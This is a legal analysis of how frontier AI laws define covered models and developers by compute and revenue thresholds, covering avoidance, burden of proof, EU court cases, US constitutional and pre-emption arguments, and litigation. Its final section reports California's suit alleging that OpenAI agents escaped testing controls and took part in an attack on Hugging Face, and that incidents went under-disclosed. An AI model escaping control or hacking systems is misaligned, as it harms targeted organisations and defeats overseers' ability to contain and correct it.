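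Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that companies may try to keep models just below the compute thresholds, but cost explains most of what developers have done. Suppose a developer cuts a planned training run from 1.2×10^26 operations to 9×10^25 and avoids $5 million in compliance costs. It also saves about $62 million in computing, and the smaller model will be cheaper to run for as long as customers use it. An outsider who saw only the smaller model would have no reason to suspect that the developer was avoiding the threshold.

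It is also not yet possible to detect AI models clustering just below a threshold. The French economists had records of every firm, with exact employee counts. For AI there are a few dozen models, and many of the compute figures are so rough that a model listed at 9×10^25 operations could easily have taken 4×10^25 or 2×10^26. No public document shows a developer choosing a model's size to escape a frontier law, but developers publish so few numbers that this is weak evidence that none has done so.

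### Drafting against avoidance

A legislature can make avoidance less rewarding without knowing how common it is. The simplest step is a better definition of affiliates, which should cover direct control and define "control". American banking law, for instance, treats a company as controlling a bank if it holds at least 25% of any class of voting shares. A similar rule would settle most questions about investors and would count all three partners of the joint venture as affiliates.

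A regulator also has to know who owns each developer. New York and the federal bill require large private developers to name everyone who owns 5% or more of them. A company that considers itself small doesn't file this information, even though its ownership may be what makes it large. Extending the duty to every frontier developer would add little burden and would help regulators find affiliates. New York's new AI office might be able to do so by regulation, because Morrison Foerster says its rulemaking power is broad and includes further reporting requirements.

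A law that adds up training runs should combine only related ones, such as runs that contribute to one service or that a company planned as one project. The five models of 4×10^25 operations each that vote on every answer would then total 2×10^26 and be covered. A rule that added up everything a company trained in a year would also cover a firm with 100 small, unrelated models.

Some laws target arrangements designed to avoid legal obligations. American merger rules disregard any step companies take to avoid notifying the government of a deal, and apply the law to the deal's substance. The EU's Digital Markets Act forbids large platforms from splitting up their services to stay below its thresholds. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required courts to look past corporate formalities when affiliated companies had structured themselves to unreasonably avoid liability.

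A clause like this should apply to a developer that divides one project between two companies, but not to one that trains a smaller model. The threshold encourages developers to train smaller models, and if those models are still dangerous, it is in the wrong place. Purpose is usually hard to prove because a company can nearly always offer a commercial reason. Merger law reduces this problem by using a test based on the arrangement's effect, and a frontier law could likewise presume avoidance when a company splits a project shortly before it would have crossed a threshold.

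A regulator with a reserve power to designate companies or models does not need to consider a company's motive for staying below a threshold. When Congress raised the $50 billion bank threshold to $250 billion in 2018, it let the Federal Reserve apply stricter rules to individual banks above $100 billion. The European Commission has a comparable power over models. If a developer just below a threshold has a 30% chance of designation, staying there saves it only 70% of the compliance cost on average. The developers most likely to be designated are those whose models are most worth examining.

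American frontier law has nothing similar so far. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise its revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them, so a laboratory exempt because it lacks sales would stay exempt until it earned more or Congress acted. California's Department of Technology can at least propose a different test. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited comments until 1 June 2026, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the deadline for the first recommendations. SB 53 directs the department to aim for a definition of large developers that covers "well-resourced" ones. A laboratory with $7 billion and no customers fits that description, but only a test based on money raised or spent would cover it.

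## Disputes over coverage before regulators and courts

In Europe, a company that disputes whether a frontier law covers it would normally challenge a European Commission decision in court. In the United States, it would more often defend itself against a state lawsuit. As of early December 2026, no court had publicly ruled on a compute threshold. The closest guides are European judgments on thresholds for online platforms and American cases on other disclosure laws.

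### Who has to prove what

The Commission can rely on the EU presumption only once it is clear that training took more than 10^25 operations. A provider that notifies the Commission supplies that fact itself. Otherwise, the Commission has to establish the figure, though it can demand documents and fine a company for misleading answers. Once the figure is established, the provider has to show that its model presents no systemic risk.

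In the United States, the state has to prove that a developer meets every part of the law's definition. Only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, and would have to show that the defendant trained a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. For the heavier duties, the Attorney General would also have to prove the company's revenue.

| Disputed point | Who must prove it in the EU | Who must prove it under US state laws |
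|---|---|---|
| Training passed the compute threshold | Commission, unless the provider has notified it | State |
| A model above the threshold is harmless | Provider | Nobody, because it makes no difference |
| A model below the threshold is dangerous | Commission, when it designates the model | Nobody, because it makes no difference |
| The company is large | Nobody, because the Act has no such test | State |

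American civil cases usually require proof that a fact is more likely than not. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations and the state's expert estimates that a model's training used 1.1×10^26, with a 90% chance that the true figure is within a factor of two. If errors in either direction are equally likely, there is about a 59% chance that the model passed the threshold, which is enough for the state to win. With an estimate of 9×10^25, the chance is about 40%, and the state loses. Judges don't apply the standard this mechanically, and they would probably give little benefit of the doubt to a developer that had destroyed its training records.

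The burden of proof settles doubts about facts, but many disputes over compute are about law. In the earlier worked example, a model crossed the American threshold only if the compute used to generate text during reinforcement learning counted. Both sides could agree on every number and still disagree about whether the law covers the model. A judge would then have to interpret the statute, and neither side bears the burden of proof on its meaning.

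In Europe, the Commission's guidelines answer many such questions, but they don't bind the EU courts. A provider could admit that it discarded nine-tenths of the synthetic text it generated, but argue in court that the discarded text was not "used for" training. The guidelines do constrain the Commission, because under settled case law an EU institution can't depart from its own published guidelines without good reason. A provider with a distilled model could therefore hold the Commission to its statement that the teacher model's training doesn't count.

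A provider normally has two months to ask the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, to annul a Commission decision. It usually can't challenge the guidelines directly, because they aren't binding, so it has to wait for a decision that applies them. An appeal to the Court of Justice is limited to points of law. The provider has to comply while the case is pending unless a judge suspends the decision.

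### Lessons from the platform cases

The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. The fashion retailer Zalando had about 83 million. It sells both its own goods and those of other companies, but only the other companies' offers make it a platform under the Act. Zalando used those companies' share of sales to estimate that about 30 million people counted toward the threshold. In September 2025, the General Court rejected this estimate. The Act counts people who see the other companies' offers, whether or not they buy anything, and Zalando couldn't separate those people from the rest. The Commission could therefore count all 83 million. Zalando announced that it would appeal.

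The same reasoning could decide a dispute over FLOP. Suppose a provider's chips performed 1.3×10^25 operations on a project, and the provider attributes 40% of them to failed experiments, which the Commission doesn't count. That leaves 7.8×10^24, below the threshold. If the provider's records separate the experiments from the final model's training, the provider should win. If the provider calculated the 40% from, say, the share of staff time spent on experiments, the Commission could rely on *Zalando* and count all the operations. But Zalando had published the total itself, so the Commission can't use the judgment to avoid establishing a total when a provider hasn't reported one.

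In September 2025, the EU's General Court annulled the European Commission's decisions setting supervisory fees for Meta and TikTok under the Digital Services Act. The largest platforms pay this fee every year, and the amount depends partly on their number of users. The Commission had set out its method for estimating users in the fee decisions themselves, but the Act required a delegated act. The annulment did not rest on the accuracy of the count, and the Court kept the decisions in effect for up to a year so that the Commission could adopt the method in the required form.

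The Commission's rules for counting FLOP aren't in a delegated act either. Article 53(5) of the AI Act permits delegated acts on how to measure training compute, but doesn't require them, and it applies to a model's technical documentation, not to the threshold. The Digital Services Act required a delegated act for the fee. A provider's argument would therefore be weaker than Meta's, at least where the guidelines interpret words in the Act. The one-third rule for modified models is easier to challenge, because the fraction appears nowhere in the Act. A Commission decision would be safer from challenge if it explained how a modification had changed the model than if it relied on the fraction alone.

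The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms as "gatekeepers", presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it passes certain thresholds for users and financial size. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, tried to rebut that presumption. It met the financial threshold through its worldwide market value, but argued that this value came mainly from its Chinese business. It also argued that TikTok was a challenger to larger rivals, had no wider set of services to lock users in, and had users who also used other networks. The General Court rejected the case in July 2024, citing TikTok's rapid growth in Europe among other reasons. ByteDance appealed.

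To rebut the presumption that they are covered, both the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act require "sufficiently substantiated" arguments that the company or model is an exception. The Digital Markets Act also lets the Commission reject arguments that do not "manifestly call into question" the presumption. The AI Act lacks this phrase, so an AI provider could argue for a somewhat lower standard. Still, *ByteDance* suggests that general criticism of the threshold won't succeed. A provider that cited research on how poorly compute predicts risk would be criticising the legislature's choice. It would have a stronger argument if it showed that its own model scores far below the leading models on tests that an outsider had repeated.

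Companies have had more success with the Commission than in court. In September 2023, the Commission accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser were not gatekeeper services, even though they exceeded the thresholds. A rebuttal clause can therefore work without litigation, at least when the regulator sees little reason to cover a service.

Amazon challenged the threshold itself, arguing that online shops don't create the systemic risks that justify the Digital Services Act's extra duties, however many customers they have. In November 2025, the General Court held that the legislature had wide discretion and had made no manifest error. The Court would probably give the same answer to a provider that asked it to strike down the 10^25 threshold as arbitrary.

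Even a provider with a strong case might win too late to gain much. Zalando waited more than two years for a judgment. ByteDance got one in about eight months under a faster procedure, but a judge had refused to suspend its duties in the meantime. A developer may replace a model within a year, so the judgment could concern a product it no longer sells, though it would still matter for the next model and for any fine.

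### Constitutional arguments against the state laws

In the United States, a developer can challenge the law itself as well as the state's evidence. It could argue, for example, that the definition is too vague to satisfy due process, citing the undefined phrase "material modifications" and the unclear wording on fine-tuned models. But a company usually can't challenge a law as vague if the law plainly covers it. The argument is therefore unlikely to help a developer whose first training run took 5×10^26 operations, because the law covers that developer whatever "material" means.

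A vagueness challenge is stronger when it comes from a company whose coverage depends on the unclear words, such as a bank that has fine-tuned a large open model. But American courts apply a lenient vagueness test to economic regulation, partly because businesses can ask a regulator what a rule means. That reasoning is weaker in California, where no agency can issue a binding answer. Even there, a judge would be more likely to read the definition narrowly than to strike it down.

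Compelled speech is a more serious objection, because these laws mostly require companies to publish information, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to make anyone speak. Courts are fairly tolerant of rules that require a business to disclose plain facts about its products, such as a model's release date, but a large developer's assessment of catastrophic risk is closer to an opinion. In 2024 the federal appeals court for California found, on similar grounds, that challenges to parts of two state laws were likely to succeed. One part required social media companies to report how they define hate speech and disinformation, and the other required online businesses to assess and report how their services might harm children.

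A state could answer that SB 53 lets each developer choose its own method and doesn't require developers to take a position on a political controversy. The state also has a stronger interest in preventing mass deaths than in learning how a website defines hate speech. The outcome would depend heavily on the standard of review. Under the strictest standard, the state would have to show that the law is narrowly tailored. A developer could then use the weaknesses of a compute threshold as evidence against the law, citing large models that pose little danger and small biological models that the law doesn't cover.

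xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has made this kind of argument against a different California law. AB 2013, which has no compute threshold, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI sued in federal court in late December 2025, days before the law took effect. In its request for a preliminary injunction, xAI argued that the law is unconstitutional on its face. According to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, the company's claims include compelled speech and poor tailoring.

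xAI also claims that the law takes its property, because its choice of training data is a trade secret. LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, notes in a commentary that the statute doesn't specify how detailed its "high-level summary" must be. A similar claim against SB 53 would be harder to make, because SB 53 allows developers to redact trade secrets from what they publish. It also doesn't require them to publish their compute figures. A coverage dispute might force a developer to reveal those figures to the state, but judges can keep such evidence confidential.

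The Constitution also limits state laws that burden interstate commerce. The compute and revenue tests apply equally to in-state and out-of-state companies, so developers cannot raise the strongest objection, that the tests discriminate against out-of-state companies. In 2023, the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the sale of pork even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. A developer would have to show that the burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds the local benefits, and publishing a few documents is a light burden for a company with $500 million in revenue.

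Two narrower objections concern geography. Cooley points out that California courts generally presume that a state law does not apply to conduct outside the state. A developer that trained a model in Texas and didn't offer it in California could rely on that presumption. New York exempts academic research at accredited colleges in the state, so a university elsewhere could claim discrimination. Courts scrutinise laws that favour local institutions much more strictly. However, few universities could train a model using more than 10^26 operations, and a court could address the exemption without striking down the rest of the law.

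### Federal pre-emption

A valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, and Congress can expressly forbid states to regulate a subject. Congress hasn't passed a frontier AI law, so neither has happened to the state frontier laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department group to sue states over their AI laws. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so the group would need a constitutional or statutory argument. By early December 2026, no federal lawsuit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act was publicly known.

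In March 2026, the White House was urging Congress to pre-empt state AI laws. Cooley advises developers to keep complying with them until Congress or the courts act. Both states have made a conflict with federal law less likely by letting developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following federal rules that the state has recognised as equivalent or stricter. In New York, a developer that does this must send the state a copy of each federal report.

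If Congress passed a frontier law that barred states from regulating any developer it covers, companies might start arguing that they *are* covered. A laboratory with no sales would probably have only the basic federal duties, so coverage would add little burden and could protect it from a state that wanted to impose heavier duties on well-funded laboratories. A company whose largest model took 9×10^25 operations to train would escape the federal duties, but a state might remain free to cover it with a lower threshold.

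### What agencies can define

If the disputed definition is federal, the court also has to decide how much weight to give the agency's interpretation. For 40 years, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a doctrine called *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright* in 2024, and judges now follow an agency's reading only as far as it persuades them. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, examines what this means for AI thresholds.

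Its main example is a dispute over a numerical limit. A federal energy law set standards for "small electric motors", and in 2010 the Department of Energy defined these as motors between 0.25 and 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower weren't small. The court found the statute ambiguous and the department's definition reasonable, so it upheld the definition under *Chevron*. Today a court would probably decide for itself which reading is better.

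*Loper Bright* matters less where Congress has expressly told an agency to define a term. The FRONTIER Act would expressly let the Under Secretary of Commerce raise the compute threshold and set criteria for substantial modifications, so rules on those subjects would be fairly safe in court. A rule that counts the compute used to train a teacher model towards the total for a student distilled from it would be much easier to challenge, unless the statute authorised it.

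Congress could reduce that risk by giving the agency broader power, but the Institute's paper warns that a court could still rule against the agency under the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in 2022, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance. In the paper's hypothetical example, a law requires licences for frontier models and lets an agency update the "technical conditions" that define them. The agency uses a compute threshold for ten years, then adds a capability test because a new kind of system needs little training compute. A sceptical court might hold that Congress hadn't clearly authorised such a large change.

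An older doctrine limiting the delegation of legislative power is less of an obstacle. It requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes for lacking one only twice, both in 1935. The FRONTIER Act's instruction to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk would easily pass the current test. Some justices want a stricter test that would require Congress to make the main policy choices itself.

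Neither *Loper Bright* nor the major questions doctrine governs how state courts read state laws, so the states' own rules matter more for SB 53 and the RAISE Act. New York's law gives a new office in its Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking authority, while California has no similar grant, as Cooley notes. The New York office could issue a rule on what makes a modification material or whether to count text generated during reinforcement learning. Companies would then know the state's position before training a model, and could challenge the rule without first risking a penalty.

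New York's office still couldn't rewrite the definition, because agencies can generally clarify a statutory definition but not override it. A rule that lowered the threshold to 10^25 would therefore fail. A rule that brought back distilled models would also be open to challenge. In 2014, New York's highest court struck down New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks because the city's health board had made a policy choice that belonged to legislators. A developer could argue that the legislature made its choice about distillation when it repealed the clause.

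In California, the Attorney General can publish an interpretation of SB 53, but a court doesn't have to accept it. The first authoritative answer on how to count compute may therefore come in a penalty case, after the company has trained the model. A company could ask a court for a declaration earlier, but only if it had a real dispute with the state rather than a hypothetical question. This uncertainty is the main drawback of leaving all changes to the legislature.

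Writing the definition into a statute protects it from most of these challenges but makes it slow to change. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by how many operations per second it could theoretically perform. The government had to keep raising the limit as ordinary computers improved, and eventually the measure became obsolete. According to the Institute's paper, the controls were then ineffective at best for several years.

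California's SB 1047 shows how a legislature might try to avoid this problem. An early version, which the state senate passed in May 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. This version could only widen the law's coverage over time. Its second test would have kept up with better training methods, but the state would have had to prove what performance a developer should have expected. Legislators later dropped that test and added the $100 million cost test, which could only narrow coverage over time.

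### California's suit against OpenAI and other litigation

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face. The Attorney General cites two general statutes in the caption of the complaint. Section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, the Unfair Competition Law, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Section 3494 of the Civil Code concerns public nuisances, meaning harm to rights that a community shares.

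Neither statute has a compute threshold or a revenue test, so the state doesn't have to prove that the models were frontier models or that OpenAI is a large developer. OpenAI responded publicly that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company had little reason to dispute coverage and did not do so in that response.

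*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state did not think the attack met SB 53's reporting threshold. An incident can therefore fall outside a frontier AI law even when the law clearly covers the developer.

California alleges, in part, that OpenAI deceived the public by saying it tested its models under strict control while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint contrasts more than 80 incidents that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators with the 27 it had disclosed publicly. The state still has to prove these allegations, but it can do so with the company's statements and incident records, without any FLOP calculations.

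The penalties also differ from those under SB 53, which are capped at $1 million per violation. California is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. If the court instead counted one violation by each defendant for each of a million misled users, the maximum would be $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits and change its practices, which could matter more than the penalties.

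Private groups are also suing under the Unfair Competition Law. Four days before the state sued, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX (*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). The plaintiffs call the defendants the "Frontier AI Companies", but this label doesn't have to match SB 53's definition. However, private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property through the practice they challenge.

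The Unfair Competition Law can also bring in other statutes, because it treats a business practice that breaks another law as "unlawful". In principle, California could use it to bring a claim based on SB 53, and whether SB 53 applied would then be part of the case. Such a claim could draw on an allegation that Forlini (2026) reported in September in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control.

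OpenAI would have trouble denying coverage if the state did this. Its revenue is far above $500 million, and it has published a framework written to meet the California law. A judge would want to know why the company had followed a law it now believed didn't apply, although the framework wouldn't prove how much compute any model took. The first real test of a compute threshold is more likely to come from a company that has never filed anything, such as one that has fine-tuned someone else's model.
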